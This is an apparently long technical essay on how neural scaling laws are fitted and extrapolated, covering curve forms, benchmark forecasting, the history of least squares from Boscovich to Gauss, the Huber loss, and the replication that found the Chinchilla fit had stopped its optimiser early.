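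The sigmoid predicted best in more than 70% of the image tasks and for four of the five translation models. For language-model loss, the sigmoid and the power law with a floor did about equally well, but the errors of the pure power law, which has no floor, were 9 to 25 times those of the power law with one. In the remaining language tests, the sigmoid tied with the fourth curve.

These tests keep model size fixed and extrapolate the amount of data by only about a factor of two. They show that a close fit is a poor guide to the exponent, but not which curve will hold for a model a hundred times larger. Some later studies hold out larger models for testing. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which studies models that predict what a robot's camera will see, fits its curves to 47 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters and tests them on 33 checkpoints of models with 4 and 8 billion.

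Caballero and colleagues tested their broken power law on Alabdulmohsin's benchmark, where it extrapolated best in 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next most successful curve was best in 14% and 10%. Some margins were small, as with a language model of 262 million parameters, where the error was 0.00079 for the broken law and 0.00092 for an ordinary power law with a floor. Caballero and colleagues note that a curve with enough breaks can fit any smooth data, which is why they rely on held-out points.

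The ranking changes again when N and D vary separately. Bryant and Liu held out roughly the most expensive 10% of runs in nine datasets, five of them from published language-model studies. Their own formula is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ,

where D counts unique training examples and T counts all examples seen, including repeats. The last term represents overfitting, when a large model memorises a small dataset. L₀ is not fitted. It equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.37 for 32,000 tokens.

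On the Chinchilla runs, the typical error was 0.8% for Bryant and Liu's formula, 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula and 6.7% for a power law with two breaks. The broken law was at a disadvantage because it had to combine model size and data into a single variable. Bryant and Liu's formula did best in 16 of 18 tests, but when they trained small models on children's stories and held out the runs that used the most compute, an older formula for repeated data had less than half its error. Their formula's floor on the Chinchilla runs is very uncertain despite its low error there, so a fit can predict nearby losses well without determining the floor.

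### Why extra terms are hard to recover

Adding more power-law terms seems a natural way to improve the fit if real curves bend, and Zhao and Ren give theoretical reasons to expect that they do. In their model of learning, the reducible loss of a finite network is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, and the faster-falling terms fade as the network grows. The slope on small models can therefore be steeper or shallower than the slope at large scale.

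They also show why a fit to small runs can rarely separate the terms. A floor plus three power laws has seven constants, and a fit can determine them all only if each one changes the predicted losses in its own way. If one power law is enough to describe the data, the other two have amplitudes of zero, and changing their exponents doesn't affect the predictions. If all three exponents are equal, only three combinations of the seven constants affect the predictions.

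The difficulty remains even when the terms differ. Over a narrow range, every power law looks like a straight line with a slight bend, and a small change in one term can offset a small change in another. Zhao and Ren prove this for a five-constant version in which theory fixes the gaps between the exponents. For short ranges, the weakest detectable signal shrinks at least as fast as the square of the range's width on a logarithmic scale. Under their bound, halving that width leaves at most a quarter of the signal, so small measurement errors turn into large errors in the constants.

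The three-point example shows the size of the effect. The curve

L = 1.552 + 0.953·x^−0.1 + 0.495·x^−0.3

passes through the same three points as L = 1.8 + 1.2·x^−0.2. Between x = 1 and x = 100 the two never differ by more than 0.0015, which is less than the seed noise of 0.002 that Porian and colleagues assumed for their lower losses. Their floors differ by 0.25. Later sections deal with the related problem of near-equivalent fits within a single formula. Here the noise hides whether the second term exists at all.

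A break that lies beyond the data is even harder to estimate. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 seeds at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. The position and size of a sharp break have almost no effect on measurements at smaller scales, so an analyst with noisy data has little evidence from which to estimate them.

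### Benchmark scores

Forecasters usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. A common approach is to predict the loss from compute, then predict the benchmark score from the loss. In the simplest version of the second step, the score is a linear function of e^(cL), where L is the loss and c is a constant.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often that relation holds. They took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and sorted the plots of score against loss by shape. Eighteen tasks (39%) followed the expected trend closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

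The text used to measure the loss could also change the result. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on one of two web datasets, models trained on either dataset followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on one of the datasets seemed clearly better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which training dataset looked better.

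They also compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in a second project. Three of the tasks had different trends in the two projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

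Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, they used the log-accuracy law from the table to relate accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss as an intermediate step. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scored zero.

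They fitted runs between 3×10^18 and 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A broken power law had an average error of 2.5 points, and each curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. In a separate comparison, the direct power law had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% to 6.7% for the two-stage fits. The broken power law matched the fitted runs most closely in that comparison but predicted the larger runs less accurately than the direct power law, with an error of 2.7%.

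Lourie and colleagues reused models from other projects and related score to loss. Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models with one recipe and related score to compute, so the choice of validation text could not affect the fit. They also dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance, which removes much of the flat stretch before a sudden rise. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted tasks that needed a sigmoid as departures from the expected trend. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular under Krajewski's method.

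The measures of success differ too. The 39% is the share of tasks whose curves have a certain shape, and no extrapolation error is reported with it. The 2.0 points are an extrapolation error, but the fit covered a 2,000-fold range of compute and was extended only slightly beyond it, on twelve benchmarks that the models could already partly solve. Krajewski and colleagues report that predictions become reliable only above a minimum compute that varies by task. When they trained on web text alone, their models stayed near chance on code and mathematics.

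Their law also assumes that accuracy can reach 100%. Benchmarks with wrong or ambiguous answers have a lower ceiling, and estimating that ceiling presents the same difficulty as estimating the floor of a loss curve. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of the law that includes this lower ceiling.

Krajewski's result is good evidence that a developer with a consistent ladder of models can forecast scores on familiar benchmarks at a few times the scale of its largest run. An outsider comparing released models has to work with mixed recipes, training data and test formats, and Lourie and colleagues saw trends change shape under those conditions.

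## From least squares to the Huber loss: how the best fit is defined

After choosing the runs and the curve's formula, the analyst needs a fitting criterion. Measurements contain errors, so the curve rarely passes through every point, and reducing the miss at one point usually increases it at another. The criterion sets how much each miss counts. Eighteenth-century astronomers and surveyors had the same problem, often with only a few observations, and devised several of the criteria that scaling studies use now.

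### From grouped equations to least squares

Until 1750, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the only solution was to have exactly as many equations as unknowns. That year the German astronomer Tobias Mayer, who was studying how the Moon wobbles as it orbits, had 27 equations from his observations of a crater and three unknowns. He divided the equations into three groups of nine, added the equations in each group, and solved the three that resulted. This method used every observation, but the answer depended on the grouping, and there was no objective rule for choosing the groups.

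Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit mathematician who had surveyed an arc of the meridian near Rome, wanted to know how much the Earth flattens at the poles. On a flattened Earth, a degree of latitude is longer near the poles than at the equator. Its length is close to a + b·sin²θ, where θ is the latitude, so he had to fit a straight line with two constants. He first used five surveys that he considered accurate enough (Triplat Horvat, Lapaine and Tutić, 2011, *Application of Bošković's Geometric Adjustment Method*), and later tried nine.

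| Survey | sin²θ | Length of a degree (toises) | Miss, Boscovich's criterion | Miss, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quito | 0 | 56,751 | 0 | +14 |
| Cape of Good Hope | 0.2987 | 57,037 | +79 | +84 |
| Rome | 0.4648 | 56,979 | −94 | −95 |
| Paris | 0.5762 | 57,074 | −76 | −80 |
| Lapland | 0.8386 | 57,422 | +90 | +78 |

Boscovich wanted the positive and negative errors to cancel and the sum of their absolute values to be as small as possible. Pulskamp (2010), in *Boscovich's Example*, solved this problem by computer and found a slope of 692 toises (a toise is about 1.95 metres). That makes the Earth's ellipticity, the flattening as a fraction of the equatorial radius, about 1/245. Least squares gives a slope of 723 toises and an ellipticity of about 1/235, so the choice of criterion made little difference here. In 1786 Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a third criterion, which minimises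 the largest absolute error.

Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in an appendix to a book on the orbits of comets. He conceded that "a degree of arbitrariness necessarily enters" when there are more equations than unknowns. *On Least Squares* recommended minimising the sum of the squared errors because this was general, exact and easy to apply, and because it kept extreme errors from having too much influence. The method keeps extreme errors small only by moving the curve towards the extreme observations. A miss of 4 counts 16 times as much as a miss of 1 under least squares, and four times as much under Boscovich's criterion. Legendre also advised discarding any observation whose error still looked too large after the fit, then fitting again.

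### Ceres and the forecast from a 41-day arc

On 1 January 1801 the Italian astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet. He followed it until 11 February, when illness, bad weather and the approaching Sun stopped him. His 19 published positions covered 41 days, about 2.4% of one orbit, from which astronomers had to predict where Ceres would reappear at the end of the year. Carl Friedrich Gauss, then 24, published an orbit in September that differed greatly from everyone else's. Franz Xaver von Zach found Ceres at the predicted position on 7 December. He recognised it as a planet on 31 December, according to *Die Wiederauffindung der Ceres 1801* (Brosche, 2002).

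Historians disagree on whether least squares had any part in this forecast. *How Ordinary Elimination Became Gaussian Elimination* (2009) includes it among Gauss's procedures. *200 years of least squares method* (Abdulle and Wanner, 2002) concludes that he used it only after the recovery, to refine the orbit with new observations. Gauss's own account supports the second view. He found an orbit that passed exactly through three observations, then adjusted it to bring it closer to the rest. In *Summary Overview of the Method Applied to the Determination of the Orbits*, he wrote that a systematic calculation could guide the adjustment, but that "a certain instinct will always be just as sure a guide."

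Abdulle and Wanner then fitted Piazzi's 19 positions by least squares. Their orbit matched the observations better than Gauss's did, but was further from the true orbit. Its eccentricity, which measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, was 0.069, against Gauss's 0.082. Small errors in some of Piazzi's measurements had a large effect on the result because the observed arc was so short.

Gauss could extrapolate from 41 days of observations to ten months later because he knew the form of the curve. He assumed only Kepler's laws, which determine the curve except for six constants. Scaling-law analysts have no equally well-established theory for choosing a formula.

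### A result from 1799 that nobody can reproduce

In 1809 Gauss published his own treatment of least squares, calling it "our principle" and saying he had used it since 1795. Legendre protested by letter that only publication establishes priority. Gauss had published no description of the method before 1805, but in 1799 a geographical journal had printed a letter in which he applied "my method" to four arcs from the French survey that defined the metre. He gave an ellipticity of 1/187 and a distance from equator to pole of 2,565,006 modules (one module is about 3.9 metres).

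The data were in print, so anyone could repeat the calculation. In 1831 the astronomer Heinrich Christian Schumacher proposed doing so. *State space description of national economies* (Petras and Podlubny, 2018), summarising an earlier history, reports that Gauss refused because a recalculation would only suggest that people could not trust him.

A century and a half later, Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, tried to reproduce the figures:

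| Calculation | Ellipticity | Equator to pole (modules) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss, 1799 | 1/187 | 2,565,006 |
| Least squares, usual formula | 1/158 | 2,564,801 |
| Boscovich's criterion, usual formula | 1/158 | 2,564,803 |
| Least squares, more exact formula, one attempt | 1/151 | 2,565,006 |

The usual formula is the straight line that Boscovich used. Weighting the arcs by their length in various ways gave ellipticities from 1/141 to 1/165, none of which matched Gauss's. Stigler suspected that Gauss had used a more exact expression for the length of an arc. One attempt with such an expression reproduced Gauss's distance to the last digit, but no attempt reproduced both his distance and his ellipticity.

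Stigler found another clue in a misprint. The journal had printed the length of one arc as 76,545.74 modules instead of 76,145.74. Gauss noticed the mistake because the wrong value gave him an ellipticity of 1/50, which the journal then misprinted as 1/150. Least squares with the usual formula gives 1/94 from the same wrong value. The mistake therefore changed Gauss's answer more than that method would explain, which again suggested that he had used a more flexible formula.

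Gauss's distance and the ordinary least-squares distance differ by 0.008%, but the ellipticities differ by 16%. The distance depends on the length of a degree at latitude 45°, near the middle of the surveyed arc, where the data determine it well. The ellipticity depends on how fast that length changes with latitude, which the data determine less well because the arc spans less than ten degrees. A scaling ladder that covers a narrow range of compute has the same weakness.

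Stigler concluded that Gauss probably used some form of least squares. Celmiņš (1998), in *The method of Gauss in 1799*, re-examined the data and concluded that neither least squares nor any other approach Gauss mentioned could give his result. Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, replied that there is no direct proof that Gauss used the method before 1805, but that nobody can refute his claim either. Gauss might have weighted the observations unequally or departed from strict procedure. He also made many arithmetical mistakes, although Stigler had dismissed that possibility because Gauss was such a good calculator.

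The testimony of Gauss's colleagues is inconclusive. Gauss said he had told von Zach about the method, but Stigler found that the journal von Zach edited credited it to Legendre alone in 1806 and 1807. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), von Zach had not known the principle before 1805. The astronomer Wilhelm Olbers confirmed Gauss's account, but only in 1816. Stigler treats the delay as reluctance, whereas Sheynin points out that Olbers published nothing between 1812 and 1815 where such a statement would have fit.

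Stigler's exact match for the distance is weak evidence for Gauss's claim, because Stigler tried several formulas and starting values before he found it. Celmiņš's failure to find a match is weak evidence against the claim, since Gauss may have used a formula or weights he didn't state, or made a mistake. The claim would have been easy to check if Gauss had described his method in 1799, even in one sentence.

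### What each criterion assumes about the errors

Gauss's book of 1809 went beyond Legendre's by giving a reason to use squares. Suppose the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability density of an error r is then proportional to e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying the densities of all the errors together gives

e^(−r₁²/2σ²) × e^(−r₂²/2σ²) × … = e^(−(r₁² + r₂² + …)/2σ²).

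This product is largest when the sum of squares is smallest, so if the errors are normal, the least-squares curve is the one that makes the observed data most probable.

Now suppose the density is proportional to e^(−|r|/b), where b sets the spread. Multiplying the densities as before puts the sum of absolute errors in the exponent, so the best curve is the one that minimizes that sum (least absolute deviations). This distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution. An error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 290 observations, compared with about once in 16,000 under the normal. If large errors are that common, a distant point is weaker evidence of where the curve should go, and the criterion should give it less weight.

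For repeated measurements of one quantity, least squares gives the mean and least absolute deviations gives the median. According to Wikipedia, Laplace tried to justify the mean using the heavier-tailed law, but arrived at the median. Gauss instead started from the mean, which was already trusted, and adopted the normal law because it made the mean the best estimate, as Abdulle and Wanner explain. His argument links least squares to normal errors but gives no independent evidence that real errors are normal. Laplace supplied some evidence with his central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent errors tend towards the normal distribution.

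Gauss later replaced this justification with one that does not assume normally distributed errors. The result, now called the Gauss–Markov theorem, applies when the curve is linear in its unknown constants and the errors average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Least squares then has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the observations.

The restriction to weighted sums matters because it excludes the median. With the heavier-tailed errors above, the theorem's conditions hold, but the median of a large sample has half the variance of the mean. With normal errors, the median's variance is about 57% larger than the mean's.

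The theorem also does not cover systematic errors. Sheynin notes that Gauss excluded them from his proof and promised a later treatment that he never wrote. The overlong warm-up in Kaplan's setup is an error of this kind. The theorem does not cover a curve with an unknown exponent and floor either, because the formula is not linear in the exponent. A similar result holds approximately for large samples with small, well-behaved errors, but scaling ladders often have too few points for it to be reliable.

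### Five points and a 25-fold difference

Suppose a developer measures an error rate at five scales and plots it on log10 axes, where one unit is a factor of ten. The points are (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, −2), (3, −3) and (4, −3). The first four lie on a line with slope −1, and the fifth is one unit above it. The developer wants to predict the error rate at x = 8, a scale 10,000 times the largest one measured.

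The averages of x and y are 2 and −1.8. The products of the deviations from these averages sum to −8 and the squared deviations of x sum to 10, so the least-squares slope is −0.8 and the line is y = −0.2 − 0.8x. For least absolute deviations, the best line is y = −x, which passes through every point except one, which it misses by 1. The least-squares line has a larger sum of absolute errors (1.2 versus 1) but a smaller sum of squared errors (0.4 versus 1).

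| Criterion | Slope | Prediction at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Least absolute deviations | −1.00 | −8.0 |
| Mayer's groups (first two points, last three) | −0.87 | −7.0 |
| Least squares | −0.80 | −6.6 |
| Smallest possible largest error | −0.75 | −6.4 |

Least squares and least absolute deviations, applied to the same data and formula, give predictions that differ by 1.4 log10 units, which is a factor of about 25 in the error rate. Boscovich's original version of least absolute deviations, which also requires the errors to sum to zero, has no single answer here, because every slope from −0.8 to −0.9 gives the same total absolute error.

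The developer could not identify the odd run by following Legendre's advice to discard large errors. The least-squares line misses the fourth point by −0.4 and the fifth by +0.4, because the fifth pulls the line towards it. If the developer discarded the fourth by mistake, the prediction would rise to −6.1.

Which prediction is better depends on why the fifth point is high. If that run had a bad learning rate, the line through the other four points predicts better. If the error rate is approaching a floor, the fifth run is the first sign of it, and both lines predict far too much improvement. A single point at the end is not enough evidence to distinguish a faulty run from a real bend in the curve, whichever fitting criterion is used.

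Least absolute deviations also gives less protection against a point far from the others along the x-axis. If the fifth run is moved to x = 6, still one unit above the line y = −x, the best line passes through that run and the second one, with a slope of −0.8. The largest run in a scaling ladder is often far from the others in this way, so one bad large run may still determine the slope, even with this criterion.

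### Huber's compromise

The statistician Peter Huber combined the two criteria in 1964. Mlodozeniec and Frei write the Huber loss for a residual z as

H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and H(z) = δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ.

Here "loss" means the penalty for a data point's residual, its distance from the fitted curve, not a language model's loss. The Huber loss grows with the square of the residual up to a threshold δ and linearly beyond it. The two parts meet smoothly at δ, where both equal δ²/2. For a residual of 10δ, the squared penalty would be 50δ², but the Huber penalty is 9.5δ². A point's influence on the fit grows with its residual up to δ and then stays constant. The corresponding error distribution is normal in the middle and has heavier, exponential tails.

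In the five-point example, the Huber fit has a slope of −1 + δ/2 and predicts −8 + 3.5δ for any threshold δ up to 0.4. The prediction is −7.65 at δ = 0.1 and −7.3 at δ = 0.2, and at δ = 0.4 the fit is identical to least squares. Changing δ can therefore move the forecast across the whole 25-fold range.

A sensible δ depends on the size of ordinary errors. Statisticians often set it at 1.345 standard deviations, where the estimate keeps about 95% of the precision of least squares if the errors are normal. The Huber loss behaves like least absolute deviations when δ is much smaller than this and like least squares when it is much larger.

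### Fitting logarithms

Most scaling studies that use the Huber loss apply it to the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. With either the Huber loss or least squares, taking logarithms measures errors relative to the size of the loss. An observation 1% above the curve has a log residual of about 0.01 at any loss. On the raw scale, a 1% miss is 0.04 at a loss of 4 and 0.02 at a loss of 2, so least squares penalizes it four times as much at the higher loss. The raw scale is the natural choice if all the runs have about the same absolute error, and the log scale if they have about the same percentage error.

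The difference is much larger for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. The error rates in the five-point example are 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001 on the raw scale. Least squares on these values gives a slope of almost exactly −1 and a prediction of −8, because the tenfold miss at the fifth point is only 0.0009 on that scale. Almost all the weight falls on the first two runs. Changing the scale moves the forecast in this example as far as switching from squares to absolute values did.

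Taking logarithms of the reducible loss has the opposite effect on the weights. Under the Chinchilla constants, a measurement error of 0.01 is 0.7% of the reducible loss in that study's smallest runs and 10% at 1.8×10^26 FLOP, so a log fit with a squared penalty penalizes the error about 200 times as much at the larger scale. The analyst must also know the floor to calculate the reducible loss, and a small error in the floor distorts the largest runs most.

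*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, describes a common shortcut, which is to take logarithms so that a power law becomes a linear equation. For the loss, log L then equals a constant plus multiples of log N and log D. This equation is easy to solve, but it multiplies the effects of model size and data, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them to a minimum loss. The shortcut therefore changes the shape of the curve as well as the assumption about errors.

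If the scatter around the curve is normal in logarithms, converting a log fit's prediction back to the original scale gives the median, which is lower than the mean. When the standard deviation is equal to a factor of two, the mean is about 27% higher than the median. For language-model losses, the scatter is usually a few percent at most, so the difference is negligible.

### The criteria in use today

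Since Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss for Chinchilla, many studies have copied it, usually with δ = 10^−3 on the natural log of the loss, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1% in the loss. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which studies models with very low numerical precision, justifies the choice by citing outliers and noise that varies from run to run. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (2025) argues that squared error lets unrepresentative points distort the curve. That is a good reason if the points far from the curve come from faulty runs, but it assumes that the analyst can rule out a real bend in the trend.

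Other studies use different thresholds. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), on training small models to imitate larger ones, sets δ at 10^−4, while Bryant and Liu set it at 0.05, 500 times higher. They note that their criterion becomes ordinary least squares when the residuals are small. For a well-measured language-model ladder, almost every residual would be below 5%, so two studies can both report a Huber fit even though one fit is close to least absolute deviations and the other to least squares.

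Even the common choice of δ = 10^−3 has different effects on different data. With the seed noise that Porian and colleagues assumed for OpenWebText2, about three-quarters of the residuals near a loss of 3 would exceed δ even if the curve were exactly right. With the noise they assumed for RefinedWeb, only about 13% would.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) bases δ on an estimate of the noise, so that the fit approaches least squares when the noise is small. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) instead tries thresholds from 10^−2 to 10^−6 and keeps the one with the highest R², which is again 10^−3. But R² measures squared error, so this test tends to favour fits close to least squares, and R² doesn't measure how well they extrapolate. The study also removes runs that stopped before their loss levelled off, because they made the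 fit unstable. Removing runs for a known fault in their training is easier to defend than relying on a threshold to reduce their weight.

Some studies use more than one criterion. Krajewski and colleagues fit their direct power law for benchmark accuracy by least squares, because it has an exact solution and nothing to tune. They fit the broken power law that they compare with it using the Huber loss, and include some low-scoring runs that they leave out of the direct fit. The direct law's slightly lower prediction error may therefore be partly due to these fitting choices, and not only to the form of the law.

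Readers cannot always tell which criterion a study used. *(Mis)Fitting* lists a 2021 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues as using absolute error and a 2023 paper by Hilton and colleagues as using squared error. Another survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), lists them the other way round. Both surveys found that most papers do little to validate their fits, so there is little evidence about which criterion gives the best predictions for larger runs.

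## Searching for the best parameters: the Chinchilla fit and its replication

After choosing the runs, the formula and the fitting criterion, the analyst has to find the parameters with the lowest score. A straight line fitted by least squares has an exact solution, but a curve with a floor generally does not, so a computer has to search for the best parameters. The search can stop in the wrong place without warning. This happened in the Chinchilla paper, and a replication revealed it two years later.

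### Why the answer has no formula

Least squares finds the best constants by setting the derivative of the summed squares to zero for each constant. For a straight line, this gives linear equations that anyone can solve by hand. For the curve L = E + A·x^−α, the condition for the exponent is

Σ (Lᵢ − E − A·xᵢ^−α)·xᵢ^−α·ln xᵢ = 0,

where i counts the runs. Each run raises a different number to the power −α, so in general no rearrangement isolates α. Taking logarithms straightens a pure power law, but with a floor it straightens only L − E, and E is unknown. The three-point calculation in an earlier section avoided the problem because the runs were evenly spaced and the curve passed exactly through all of them.

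The Huber loss adds a complication, because the analyst cannot know which runs fall on which side of its threshold before finding the curve.

### Chinchilla's third method

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute in three ways. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, fitted a parabola at each of several budgets, and fitted the five-constant formula to the final losses of all the runs. The exponents for the best model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The third method, which produced the famous constants, has five steps:

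1. Replace E, A and B with their logarithms. This keeps all three positive and brings numbers of very different sizes onto a similar scale. The predicted log loss is then ln(e^(ln E) + e^(ln A − α·ln N) + e^(ln B − β·ln D)).
2. Subtract the logarithm of the observed loss, apply the Huber loss with δ = 0.001, and add up the results over all the runs. Hoffmann and colleagues report that larger thresholds overfitted the low-compute runs and predicted larger held-out runs poorly, while smaller thresholds made no difference.
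3. Set up a grid of starting values, with five each for α and β (from 0 to 2), five for ln E (from −1 to 1), and six each for ln A and ln B (from 0 to 25). Together they make 4,500 starting points.
4. Run the L-BFGS optimiser from each one. At every step it calculates the slope of the criterion with respect to each constant, estimates the curvature from how the slopes changed over recent steps, and moves to where the criterion should be lower. It stops when the slope or the latest improvement falls below a threshold.
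5. Keep the result with the lowest criterion.

L-BFGS only moves downhill, so it can settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this risk by using many starting points, and they checked that the winning start was not on the edge of the grid. Neither precaution helps if every search stops too soon. A denser grid does not guarantee a better result either. When Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the runs behind Meta's Llama 3 models, a grid of 32 starting points reached a lower value of the criterion than a grid of 3,125.

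### Recovering the runs from a figure

The Chinchilla paper printed the constants but no table of losses. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered many of the losses from one of the Chinchilla paper's scatter plots. The plot was a vector graphic, so its file stored the coordinates and colour of every dot. A dot's position gave the model size and compute, which together determine the number of tokens, and its colour gave the loss.

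The colour scale ran from 2.00 to 5.00 in 256 shades, so each shade covers about 0.36% of the loss. That is fine enough to read most losses to about 0.01, but coarser than the Huber threshold of 0.1%. The Huber criterion therefore behaves more like least absolute deviations on the recovered data than it would on exact losses.

The figure contained 245 points, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 models. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five of the points, all from large models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some models in that part of the plot had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues found no explanation for this.

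Dropping points can bias a fit, so Besiroglu and colleagues repeated their analysis with all 245. Including the five outliers raised β from 0.37 to 0.45 and B from about 2,100 to 12,500 (with a standard error of 62,000). But the exponent for the best model size stayed at 0.512, and the published constants still fitted the data badly.

### Two sets of constants

The published law and the refitted one are

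L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The two fits have similar terms for model size. Their floors and values of β differ by more than four standard errors. The two values of B are numerically further apart, but the new one has a standard error of about 1,300 because a higher B can largely offset a higher β over the range of the data.

To compare the two laws, Besiroglu and colleagues converted the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the errors and let its width vary. The log-likelihood of the 240 points was 635.0 with the published constants and 879.8 with the refitted ones. If the published constants had been correct, refitting all five would typically have raised the log-likelihood by about 2.5. It rose by 245, so the recovered data are about 10^106 times as probable under the refitted law as under the published one.

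Besiroglu and colleagues also calculate that the optimal ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter with the published constants, but about 20 with the refitted ones. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the refitted law gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used.

The conflict was already visible in the 2022 Chinchilla paper. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the paper's first method gave an optimum of 1.5 trillion tokens and its third gave 4.1 trillion. The refit removes this conflict, but for much larger runs, of 10^26 FLOP or more, it is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

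### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the third method's exponent, a width of 0.001. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to 4,000 resampled copies of their 240 points and found a standard error of 0.018. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors on each side, so its width is

2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046.

That is 46 times as wide as the published interval. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 46², or about 2,100, times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that is roughly 510,000. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded the width up to 0.05, which makes the factor 2,500 and the total 600,000. Both totals are more than a thousand times the number of runs Hoffmann and colleagues had.

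Losses recorded partway through each run would have supplied more points, but Besiroglu and colleagues doubted that this was the answer. According to the paper, the fit used final losses, and losses from early in a run are too high because the learning rate has not yet fallen. Points from the same run also tend to fall on the same side of the fitted curve. If 500 runs each supplied 1,000 losses, with a correlation of 0.5 between losses from the same run, together they would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent points.

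### The search that stopped early

The first version of the replication, from April 2024, did not establish the cause. It raised the possibility that Hoffmann and colleagues had plotted their data wrongly, which would make the recovered points wrong too. One of the original authors then explained the cause to the replicators, who reported it in a second version in May. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up, and had left the optimiser's stopping thresholds at their default values. When Besiroglu and colleagues made the same mistake on the recovered data, they obtained the published law, which also answered the doubt about the plot. The second version kept the refitted law and the criticism of the interval.

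Averaging divides the criterion by the number of runs, which does not change the parameters that minimise it. But the optimiser's stopping thresholds are fixed, so it stops sooner when the criterion is smaller. By default, the version of L-BFGS in SciPy, a widely used Python library, stops when the slope in every direction is below 10^−5 or, if the criterion is below 1, when a step reduces it by less than about 2×10^−9.

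With δ = 0.001, one run can add at most 0.001 to the slope for ln E, however badly the curve fits it. Averaging over 240 runs reduces that maximum to about 0.000004. Even if two runs contributed the maximum in the same direction, the slope would still be below the threshold. If the objective were a sum instead of an average, a single run could produce a slope 100 times the threshold.

The second stopping rule causes similar trouble. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the average Huber loss of a Chinchilla fit is about 8×10^−6. With an average that small, the default rule ends the search when a step improves the loss by less than about 0.03%. If the loss were summed over the 240 runs instead, the search would continue until the improvement fell to about 0.0001%.

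Small improvements matter here because the criterion has a long, shallow valley where changing β, B and the floor together barely affects the fit. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the slope is proportional to the distance from the lowest point. If a search using the sum stops 0.0004 from the best β, one using the average can stop 240 times as far away, or about 0.1. The published and refitted values of β differ by about 0.09.

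Early stopping probably explains the narrow interval as well. If the optimiser always stops before moving far from its starting point, refits to different samples will give similar estimates, even though none has reached its best fit.

### A third decimal place

The second version of the replication also identified a rounding problem. The fitted value of β was 0.2849, but the paper printed 0.28. This looks harmless until the exponent is applied to a very large number. The change multiplies the data term by D^0.0049, which at 100 billion tokens is

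e^(0.0049 × 25.3) ≈ 1.13.

The printed law therefore makes the data term about 13% too large. Rounding and early stopping have different effects on the predictions, as three examples show:

| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Chinchilla | 1.8×10^26 FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 2.58 | 1.94 | 1.79 |
| With β = 0.2849 | 2.52 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Refitted | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.87 |

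The first column is within the range of the data. There the printed law predicts a loss 0.05 higher than the refitted law does, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that it overshot the recovered losses by the same amount on average. Restoring β removes almost all of this gap, so rounding accounts for much of the poor fit, but not all of it. Even after Besiroglu and colleagues adjusted the floor so that the printed law's errors averaged zero, those errors were clearly larger than the refit's (p = 1.4×10^−10).

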